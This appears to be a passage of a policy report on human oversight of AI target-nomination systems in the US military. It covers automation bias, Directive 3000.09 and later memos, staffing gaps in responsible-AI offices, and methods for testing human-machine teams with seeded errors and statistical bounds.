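Military Times reports that a congressional human rights commission opened a hearing in September 2026 with the story of Ellison, who could see the men and had the authority to stop the shooting. An officer approving an AI-generated target may have neither that view nor that authority. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission. She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Her testimony did not include measurements of how often this happens, but a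 force could check each of the three.

Commanders can settle much of the decision before an officer sees a target. If a commander decides that a score of 80 percent is enough, an analyst who rejects a nomination with 85 percent is questioning the commander's order as well as the machine's score. Steven Feldstein, now at the Carnegie Endowment, similarly argued that if commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, the system works within limits that people have set. Training the analyst to be more sceptical will not change those limits.

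Quotas and tempo can have the same effect without any order to lower standards. The careful reviewer in the worked example approved 865 of 1,000 nominations, of which 10 were wrong. If a commander demanded 950 approvals from the same list, the reviewer could reject only the 50 most suspicious nominations and, even with the same skill, would approve about 22 wrong ones.

Paperwork can also make refusal harder than approval. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the supply of counter-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (2026), anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. There are good reasons for this, since an unexplained refusal may leave a base undefended. Under the memo, equipment also counts as a success only when operators have the training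 and permissions to use it. But a similar rule for strikes would change how people in a targeting cell decide. If each explanation took ten minutes, the careful reviewer's 135 rejections would require 22.5 hours of writing, while the 865 approvals would require none. Requiring a short reason for every decision would be fairer.

Rank adds to the pressure, because a junior analyst who doubts a target may have to contradict a colonel who has already endorsed it. The Gettysburg investigation found that sailors did not step in forcefully enough to stop a mistake. A staff could ask junior members to record their judgement before they hear the senior officer's. This is easy to do, but it will not help if an analyst who objects is then given a worse assignment, because people learn whether they may refuse more from what happened to the last person who did than from the written procedure.

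Responsibility can become so divided that each person assumes someone else has checked. Before the Minab strike, some users expected the software to flag stale intelligence, while its supplier said it was not responsible for detecting such faults. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose in *AI Decision Support Systems* naming one person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement involving AI-generated targets. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 likewise keeps commanders at every level personally accountable for their obligations, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

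Naming a person makes clear who must answer for a strike, but gives that person no more evidence. Ramos immediately told the commander that he had made the decision himself, and could explain what he had seen and heard. A commander who approves 1,000 targets can accept responsibility for all of them but still be unable to explain why a particular building was on the list.

### What the rules require

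The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to the Department of Defense's summary, the 2023 text requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must also have performed adequately under realistic conditions, and their users must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

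The word "appropriate" allows the standard to vary between systems. For a missile defence gun, most of the judgement may go into setting limits beforehand, while a strike on a warehouse may require an officer to study the evidence. This flexibility also makes it hard to show that a force has broken the rule, because there is no minimum for time, information or training. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revised directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called it an inadequate response to the risks. Congress has added some outside scrutiny by requiring the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it waives the directive, and to explain why, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

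The directive also applies only to weapons and not to decision-support systems, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out. Software that helps choose 1,000 targets a day can therefore be exempt from a review that a single loitering munition would have to pass. The software's ranking and filtering shape the decision before a person makes it, although the usual justification for the exemption is that a person still decides.

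They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to these systems and require careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle, with auditable logs. That would formally close the gap, but the review needs enough staff. Spending 15 minutes on each of 1,000 targets at each of four stages would take 1,000 hours. If a force adopted the rule without adding staff or reducing the number of targets, reviewers would probably approve targets quickly instead of examining them carefully.

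On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Yearly reviews make sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the pace of the first one. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new text shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline fell in early September. Military Times still gave the 2023 wording as the requirement when it reported on that month's hearing, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has completed the revision.

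The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and does not specify how much training is enough.

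The draft text that states discussed in 2025 at the UN talks on autonomous weapons dealt with automation bias among operators. The talks proceed by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. Because the talks focus on autonomous weapons, an agreement would leave out most software that only recommends targets.

### Who is left to do the work

Two official reviews in 2026 found that the Pentagon had too few staff in the offices meant to support careful use of force and of AI. Neither counted the analysts and officers who review targets, so how long they have for each target remains unknown.

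The Defense Department's inspector general examined a 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Then two senior officials separately proposed cutting or ending much of the programme. The defence secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but parts of the department had already acted as if he had approved the cuts. The steering committee stopped meeting, the Army stopped paying for a database of civilian harm, and many specialists left or moved to other work. One combatant command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025.

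Slow hiring, a lack of qualified people and poor guidance from the steering committee had already delayed the plan before the cuts. The loss affects the military as well as civilians. Officials from the Joint Staff and the combatant commands told the inspector general that cutting these posts increases the risk to their own troops and missions, and that misidentified targets waste munitions.

The Joint Staff disputed parts of the review and said the department was still meeting its legal duties. The Pentagon's policy chief did not accept that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance with the law, so that recommendation remains unresolved. Wes Bryant, who led harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, thinks the remaining work has little or no influence on operations. According to The Intercept (2026), he was one of more than 30 people the department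 pushed out of the centre, so he knows its work well but also has a grievance.

The second review came in October from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. It covered "responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and officials did not expect to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan were still incomplete in April. A council for sharing solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the department said more collaboration could have helped with problems they had during that time.

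The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. If the three staff divided these equally, each would have 126, compared with about 38 if all ten posts were filled. Other parts of the department also have their own responsible-AI leads. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon cannot say exactly how large its AI workforce is or which posts need AI skills, so it is hard to tell whether those leads make up for the vacancies.

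GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, and some were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because operators who notice a model getting worse need someone to report it to.

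### The case for moving faster

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force, sets faster timelines for development, and calls for the department to measure how new AI capabilities contribute to its missions. The argument is that rivals are investing heavily in military AI, so slow approval also harms people, such as a crew that lacks a working counter-drone system when it is attacked. The counter-drone memo applies this reasoning and tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment.

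The strategy also changes what "responsible" means. According to GAO, it requires models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. Supporters can argue that elected governments and commanders, not software companies, should decide how to use a lawful weapon. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with coercive measures against the company, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If suppliers may not set limits, the military must rely more on its own rules, testers and specialists, so the vacancies become more serious.

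Speed and care do not always conflict. The Pentagon originally presented responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, because people are quicker to use a system they have reason to trust. Feldstein told the September hearing that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery, so delaying a tool that compares old target records with new images could lead to civilian deaths.

Early fielding can also teach staff where a system fails and give them practice with those failures, as it did in the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises, where soldiers could report problems to the developers before anyone's life depended on the system. If a force sends the same system straight to a busy targeting cell, with a quota to meet and nobody assigned to monitor it, the staff may learn about its weaknesses only from an investigation after a strike.

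## Testing people and machines together

Armed forces can find many of a system's weaknesses before anyone gets hurt if they test the software with the people who will use it. Testing the software alone is not enough, because a team using a more accurate model can still make more mistakes than a team using a less accurate one.

Suppose a force is choosing between two models that nominate targets. In 1,000 nominations each, model A makes 50 errors and model B makes 80. Model A's errors are mostly subtle, such as a civilian lorry of a type the enemy also uses, and analysts catch only 20 percent of them. Model B's errors are mostly obvious, such as a haystack labelled as a launcher, and analysts catch 75 percent. So 40 of model A's errors get past the analysts, compared with 20 of model B's. If analysts reject about the same number of correct nominations with either model, the force should choose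 model B, unless they have no time to check nominations, in which case it should choose model A.

Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues more broadly that armed forces should look for "cognitive fit" within human-machine teams instead of concentrating on the model's reliability. In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a standard system to test people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same missions, according to Peck (2026) in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*. The published DASH results lack this comparison.

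### From requirements to updates

Human-systems integration is the part of military acquisition that fits equipment, staffing, training and procedures to the people who will use a system. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) lists seven areas: human factors engineering, manpower, personnel, training, safety and occupational health, force protection and survivability, and habitability. A test that covers only the display therefore leaves out most of these areas, including whether there are enough operators to monitor it.

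The work should start with the requirements. According to the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), US policy is that planning for human-systems integration begins early in a programme. A requirement that a model must detect 95 percent of launchers doesn't cover the crew's performance. A better one might be that a crew of four, in the tenth hour of a shift and handling 60 target nominations an hour, must reject at least 80 percent of the wrong nominations and no more than 10 percent of the right ones. That allows four minutes of one person's time for each nomination. If the crew can't meet the requirement, the programme can change the software, the number of people or the pace.

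Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2020), engineers should have users try features often during design and should manage human-systems risks throughout the programme. Developmental testing follows, to find problems early. The department's guidebook for this stage, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), recommends testing calibrated trust and human-machine teaming to avoid costly rework. In operational testing, typical users then carry out realistic missions. After fielding, someone has to keep measuring performance, because both the software and its users will change.

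Testing varies with how the Pentagon buys a system. GAO found in December 2025 that test policies for software and urgently needed equipment included some good practices, such as involving testers early and collecting user feedback repeatedly, while policies for major programmes largely did not. A targeting application bought as software may therefore get more user testing than a new air defence system bought as a major programme, even though the air defence crew would have far less time to correct a mistake.

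### The Pentagon's 2024 guidance

In May 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office published four frameworks for testing AI (CDAO, 2024). They cover the model, its integration with other equipment, its integration with people, and its performance in realistic operations. The office's slides, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), define human-systems testing as evaluating how well an AI capability helps people observe and orient to their environment, make informed decisions and carry out their missions. For the launcher beside the warehouse, a test of the model would check whether the box is in the right place, while a human-systems test would check whether the analyst noticed the warehouse, understood the risk and made a better decision than without the box.

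The frameworks are guidance. Binding rules followed in December 2024 with the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Under the manual, testers must evaluate, among other things:

- what the person and the system are each supposed to do, and what might stop them
- how easy the system is to use, and whether its instructions are adequate
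- how often it does its tasks correctly, how often it does unintended things and how fast it responds
- whether users can predict and interpret its actions, including outside its normal operating conditions
- whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm

Testers also have to use cases that the developers have never seen. It makes sense to test crews on new cases too, because they will do unrealistically well on cases they remember from training.

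The manual sets no pass marks for people's performance, so one test team could accept a catch rate that another would consider dangerous. It also describes workload as how much work the system can handle, whereas human factors specialists usually use the term for the demand on the person. The manual includes confidence between the user and the system, but more confidence is an improvement only if the system's performance justifies it.

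The manual's largest gap is generative AI, which it excludes until test procedures mature. Maven's users can already query data through language models, and a chatbot produced the false report about the Chinese ship. Testers can use the manual's questions about users for such tools, but the manual does not require them to.

The frameworks' announcement and the binding policy were both still on official websites in July 2026. But GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless the requirement is set by statute. The manual is departmental policy, so the board can probably waive parts of it for a particular system, though it is unclear whether the board has done so.

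### The European annex

The European Defence Agency's May 2025 human factors annex instead uses the fictional drone attack described earlier as an example. It lists the good and bad effects of the drone's autonomy on the task, the individual, the team, the organisation, and national and regulatory bodies. It contains no test measures and does not require anyone to run a test.

The annex considers people whom a test of the operator alone would leave out. Friendly troops may be uneasy with an armed autonomous drone overhead. When the operator loses the video feed, she asks other units what is happening, which adds to their work and may distract them. If the drone hits friendly forces, she may suffer lasting trauma over something she could not stop. The annex recommends that the organisation share responsibility.

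The American manual is more useful for deciding what to record about the system and its users, while the European annex helps testers choose whose performance to include. A tester who used both might find that terminal guidance lowers the drone operator's workload but doubles the radio traffic at the next command post.

### Measures and their weaknesses

| Measure | How testers obtain it | Main weakness |
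|---|---|---|
| Workload rating | Users rate mental demand, time pressure and effort | Someone who has stopped checking may report a low workload |
| Situation awareness probe | Testers pause a simulation, hide the screens and ask what is happening | The pause interrupts the task, and the questions hint at what to watch |
| Correct acceptance and rejection | Testers compare decisions with verified answers | Rates depend on how hard and how rare the errors are |
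| Time to notice a failure | Testers start a clock when they cause a fault | Crews who never notice have no time to average |
| Recovery time | Testers time the return to normal work | The software may restart long before the staff clear the backlog |

Workload ratings are most informative alongside performance. If a new display lowers the rating and the crew still catches 80 percent of errors, the display has probably made the job easier. If the catch rate also falls, to 50 percent, the crew may be doing less of the job. The manual also mentions physiological measurements, which don't rely on people's own accounts, but a faster pulse can come from heat or fear as well as mental effort.

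Average detection times can make a display that hides failures look better. Suppose nine of ten crews notice a lost sensor with the old display, and those nine take 60 seconds on average. With the new display, only five of ten notice, but those five take 30 seconds on average. The new display seems twice as fast, even though half the crews using it never notice the fault. Testers should report the share of crews that notice within a useful time, such as before they would have to fire.

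#### Trust and reliance

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system because a questionnaire is quick and cheap. But trust is an attitude, and safety depends on what people do. Two crews could both rate their trust in a system at six out of seven and accept 95 percent of its correct nominations. If one crew accepts 20 percent of the wrong nominations and the other accepts 90 percent, the second provides almost no protection against the system's errors, even though its trust score is the same.

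People can also rely on a system they distrust. An officer with 20 seconds per target may doubt the software and approve its nominations anyway because there is no time to check. Others may not know what influenced them, like the Australian cadets who blamed labels that had no detectable effect.

Testers get better evidence by observing how people rely on the machine. They can record each person's own answer before showing the machine's advice, then count only the cases where the two disagreed. The published West Point figures do not separate these cases. Switching from a wrong answer to right advice is good reliance, and switching from a right answer to wrong advice is over-reliance. This method shows only how people treat advice that comes after their own judgement, so if the real system shows its answer first, testers also need trials in that order.

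Trust ratings can still help to explain behaviour. If a crew keeps switching off a good system, their answers may show that they distrust it because of a fault that engineers fixed months ago.

### Analysing failures before the test

A test can measure only the failures it includes. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to look for failures during design. The analyst draws a diagram of who does what and in which order, marks every point where the person and the machine exchange something, and asks how each exchange could go wrong. The analyst then adapts these general failures to the particular system and traces their causes and effects through the diagram.

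For each exchange, the analyst considers what the person does with the system. People may use it as intended, use it for something it was not designed for, abuse it or stop using it. The analyst also puts six questions to the machine's output:

- Accuracy: how often is the output acceptable?
- Bias: do the errors have a pattern?
- Variability: does the same input always produce the same output?
- Stability: does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
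- Uncertainty: does the system take account of doubtful inputs and report its own doubt?
- Robustness: does performance decline gradually near the limits of what the designers planned for?

The paper's example is an invented air traffic control system that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. In one possible failure, the controller cannot understand a recommendation in time. The analysts trace this back to possible causes, such as data near the limits of the design or small changes that keep altering the recommended order. They also trace it forward to possible effects. The controller may begin to ignore the system or may accept recommendations without understanding them. A warning near the design limits could address the first cause, while training and monitoring for unusual patterns of acceptance could address the effects.

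Larwood and colleagues did not apply the method to a weapon, but the steps also suit a tool that nominates targets.

| Exchange | Possible failure | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software gives the analyst a ranked list | The order changes whenever new data arrive | The analyst loses their place and checks only the top entries | Keep the order fixed for ten minutes unless a target becomes urgent |
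| Software labels an object | Fog takes the image outside tested conditions, but the score stays high | The analyst approves a lorry as a launcher | Show a warning and require another type of sensor |
| Analyst rejects a nomination | The software lists it again the next day | Another officer approves it | Attach the rejection and its reason to the target |
| Analyst approves a nomination | The analyst has not opened the evidence | The commander assumes that someone has checked it | Record what the analyst opened and test with seeded errors |

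Each control needs its own analysis. If the list stays fixed for ten minutes, for example, an analyst might overlook a launcher that has just begun preparing to fire, so someone has to define which changes are urgent and test whether the software recognises them.

The method identifies possible failures but does not estimate how often they will happen. Its results depend on the analysts' imagination, and the paper does not test whether teams who use it find more failures than teams who don't. It is mainly useful to testers for producing a list of mistakes to include in the test.

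### A test with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that testers place in a test or exercise to measure how often people catch it. To test a targeting cell, testers could collect 300 incorrect target nominations from past mistakes and the failure analysis. Some should repeat an error in the cell's own reference database, since reviewers with no other source will probably miss those. Testers then mix the seeded errors with correct nominations that match them in format, age and level of detail.

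Crews should consist of ordinary users, including recent arrivals, rather than the developers' best demonstrators. Nominations should arrive with the same rushes and lulls as on a real busy day. To measure the effect of fatigue, testers can have each crew work once when rested and once at the end of a night shift, on different cases of similar difficulty. Half the crews should do the tired session first, or practice could hide the effect. To simulate degraded data, testers can delay satellite images, cut the video or make one sensor unreliable. They should run some sessions with a single change and others with several, because a tired crew might cope with missing video but not with a rush of nominations as well.

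The Defense Innovation Unit also wants its test system to simulate stress and damaged networks, and to include attempts to confuse the AI. Tests should expose the crew as well as the model to these attacks, because an attack that changes a label matters less if analysts quickly notice it.

Testers can tell crews that an exercise includes seeded errors, but not how many there are or where. They must keep seeded nominations away from real weapons, because a crew that fails to spot one will approve it. The safest place for these tests is a simulation or an exercise with no live link to a strike unit.

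#### How many errors are enough

If a crew catches every seeded error, its true miss rate could still be above zero. Suppose the rate is p. The chance of catching n independent errors in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent, and for large n it is roughly

3/n

By the rule of three, if none of 30 seeded errors is missed, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. With no misses in 100, it could be as high as about 3 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 seeded errors with no misses, or about 475 with one miss.

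This standard is hard to meet, since even a crew that misses only 0.5 percent of errors has a 22 percent chance of catching all 300. The careful reviewer in the earlier example, who missed 20 percent, would have no realistic chance. If that reviewer missed 20 of 100 seeded errors, the test would put the true miss rate between about 13 and 29 percent, which is precise enough for many staffing decisions. A force needs 300 or more seeded errors only if it wants to claim that its crews almost never miss one.

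The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If ten crews each judge the same 30 errors, testers get 300 results but learn about only 30 kinds of mistake. Even with 300 different errors, people on the same crew share training and habits. If each crew judges m errors and results within a crew have a correlation of r, the useful number of trials is about

n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

If a test uses 300 errors, 30 per crew, and results within a crew have a correlation of 0.1, it provides about as much information as 77 independent errors. If the crews miss none, the upper limit on the miss rate is then about 4 percent instead of 1 percent. Testers can reduce this problem by using more crews with fewer errors each.

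Seeded errors also have to be rare if real ones are, because people search differently when errors are common. If 1 percent of nominations are wrong, a test with 300 errors needs 30,000 nominations, which would take 1,500 hours to review at three minutes each. Raising the share to 5 percent cuts this to 300 hours but probably overstates how well the crew would do in practice. A compromise is to run most of the test at 5 percent and some of it at 1 percent, to see how much the catch rate falls.

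### Why an update reopens the question

An update that makes a model more accurate can still make the team of staff and model perform worse. In the earlier example of dusty weather, staff investigated the nominations made in dust, which contained 30 of the model's 50 errors. If they find every error there, 20 wrong nominations pass. An update then cuts the model's errors by 40 percent, to 30, of which only 5 occur in dust. If staff still investigate only the nominations made in dust, 25 wrong nominations pass.

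Other changes, such as a new sensor, a lower threshold or different wording on the screen, can have similar effects by changing what users notice. The 2024 manual requires programmes to monitor for changes that may call for more testing, and testers to support ways to return to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* that traditional human factors methods need adapting for systems that require evaluation after deployment. Users' behaviour can change even if the software does not, for instance if they check less after months without a visible error.

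Under the Pentagon's strategy, a main purchasing criterion is whether suppliers can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Ten reviewers would need 150 hours each, nearly four working weeks, for the realistic 1,500-hour test. That would leave almost no time within the 30 days to prepare the test, analyse the results or fix any problems.

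After an update, testers can avoid repeating every test by running the old and new models on the same stored cases and giving crews the cases where the answers differ. If the new model's errors resemble the old one's, a small test may be enough. If they occur in different kinds of cases, the rate at which crews caught the old errors is no longer good evidence of how well they will catch the new ones, and the crews need new training and a larger test. Stored cases may not include the conditions in which the new model fails, so testers always need some new cases as well.

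### Hurried deployment and learning in the field

In 2026, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body with more than 3,000 members, criticised hurried AI deployment in its statement *The AI Danger In the Making*. The society wants developers to test whether AI performs accurately in the context where people will use it, whether unexpected behaviour can be detected and corrected, and whether the AI helps the people monitoring it to understand its decisions and respond to its errors. Since October 2024, a working group has been managing the society's *Proposed Standard* for testing people and AI together, which does not cover verification of the AI alone.

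Pentagon leaders give more weight to the danger of delay. Defense Secretary Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that barriers in testing now count as operational risks. Stanley (2026), the head of the Pentagon's AI office, told Congress in May that the war with Iran was proving the value of AI-enabled warfare. Stanley considered it settled that the technology works and saw the remaining question as how to extend it to more than three million users.

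Field use can reveal problems that tests miss. A simulated enemy does only what the testers thought of, and no exercise fully reproduces the fear of a crew under attack. A force that waits for a perfect test will also keep using its old methods, which have errors of their own. But when a force learns from field use, its mistakes harm people, and it may not discover most of them. If 1 percent of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target and investigators discover one in five of those mistakes, the force learns of two out of ten, and commanders could easily dismiss those two as isolated accidents.

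A force can test a new model in real conditions at less risk by running it alongside the old one without letting its output affect decisions. This shows how the model performs against the actual enemy and weather, but not how crews respond to its advice, because they are not using it. Crews still need a test with deliberately planted errors.

The published counts of targets struck in Iran do not show how many were the wrong targets. Investigators have to check a random sample of strikes to measure that in the field, and the rule of three also applies here. If nobody reports a wrong target in 300 strikes but investigators have examined only 30 at random, the true error rate could still be about 10 percent.
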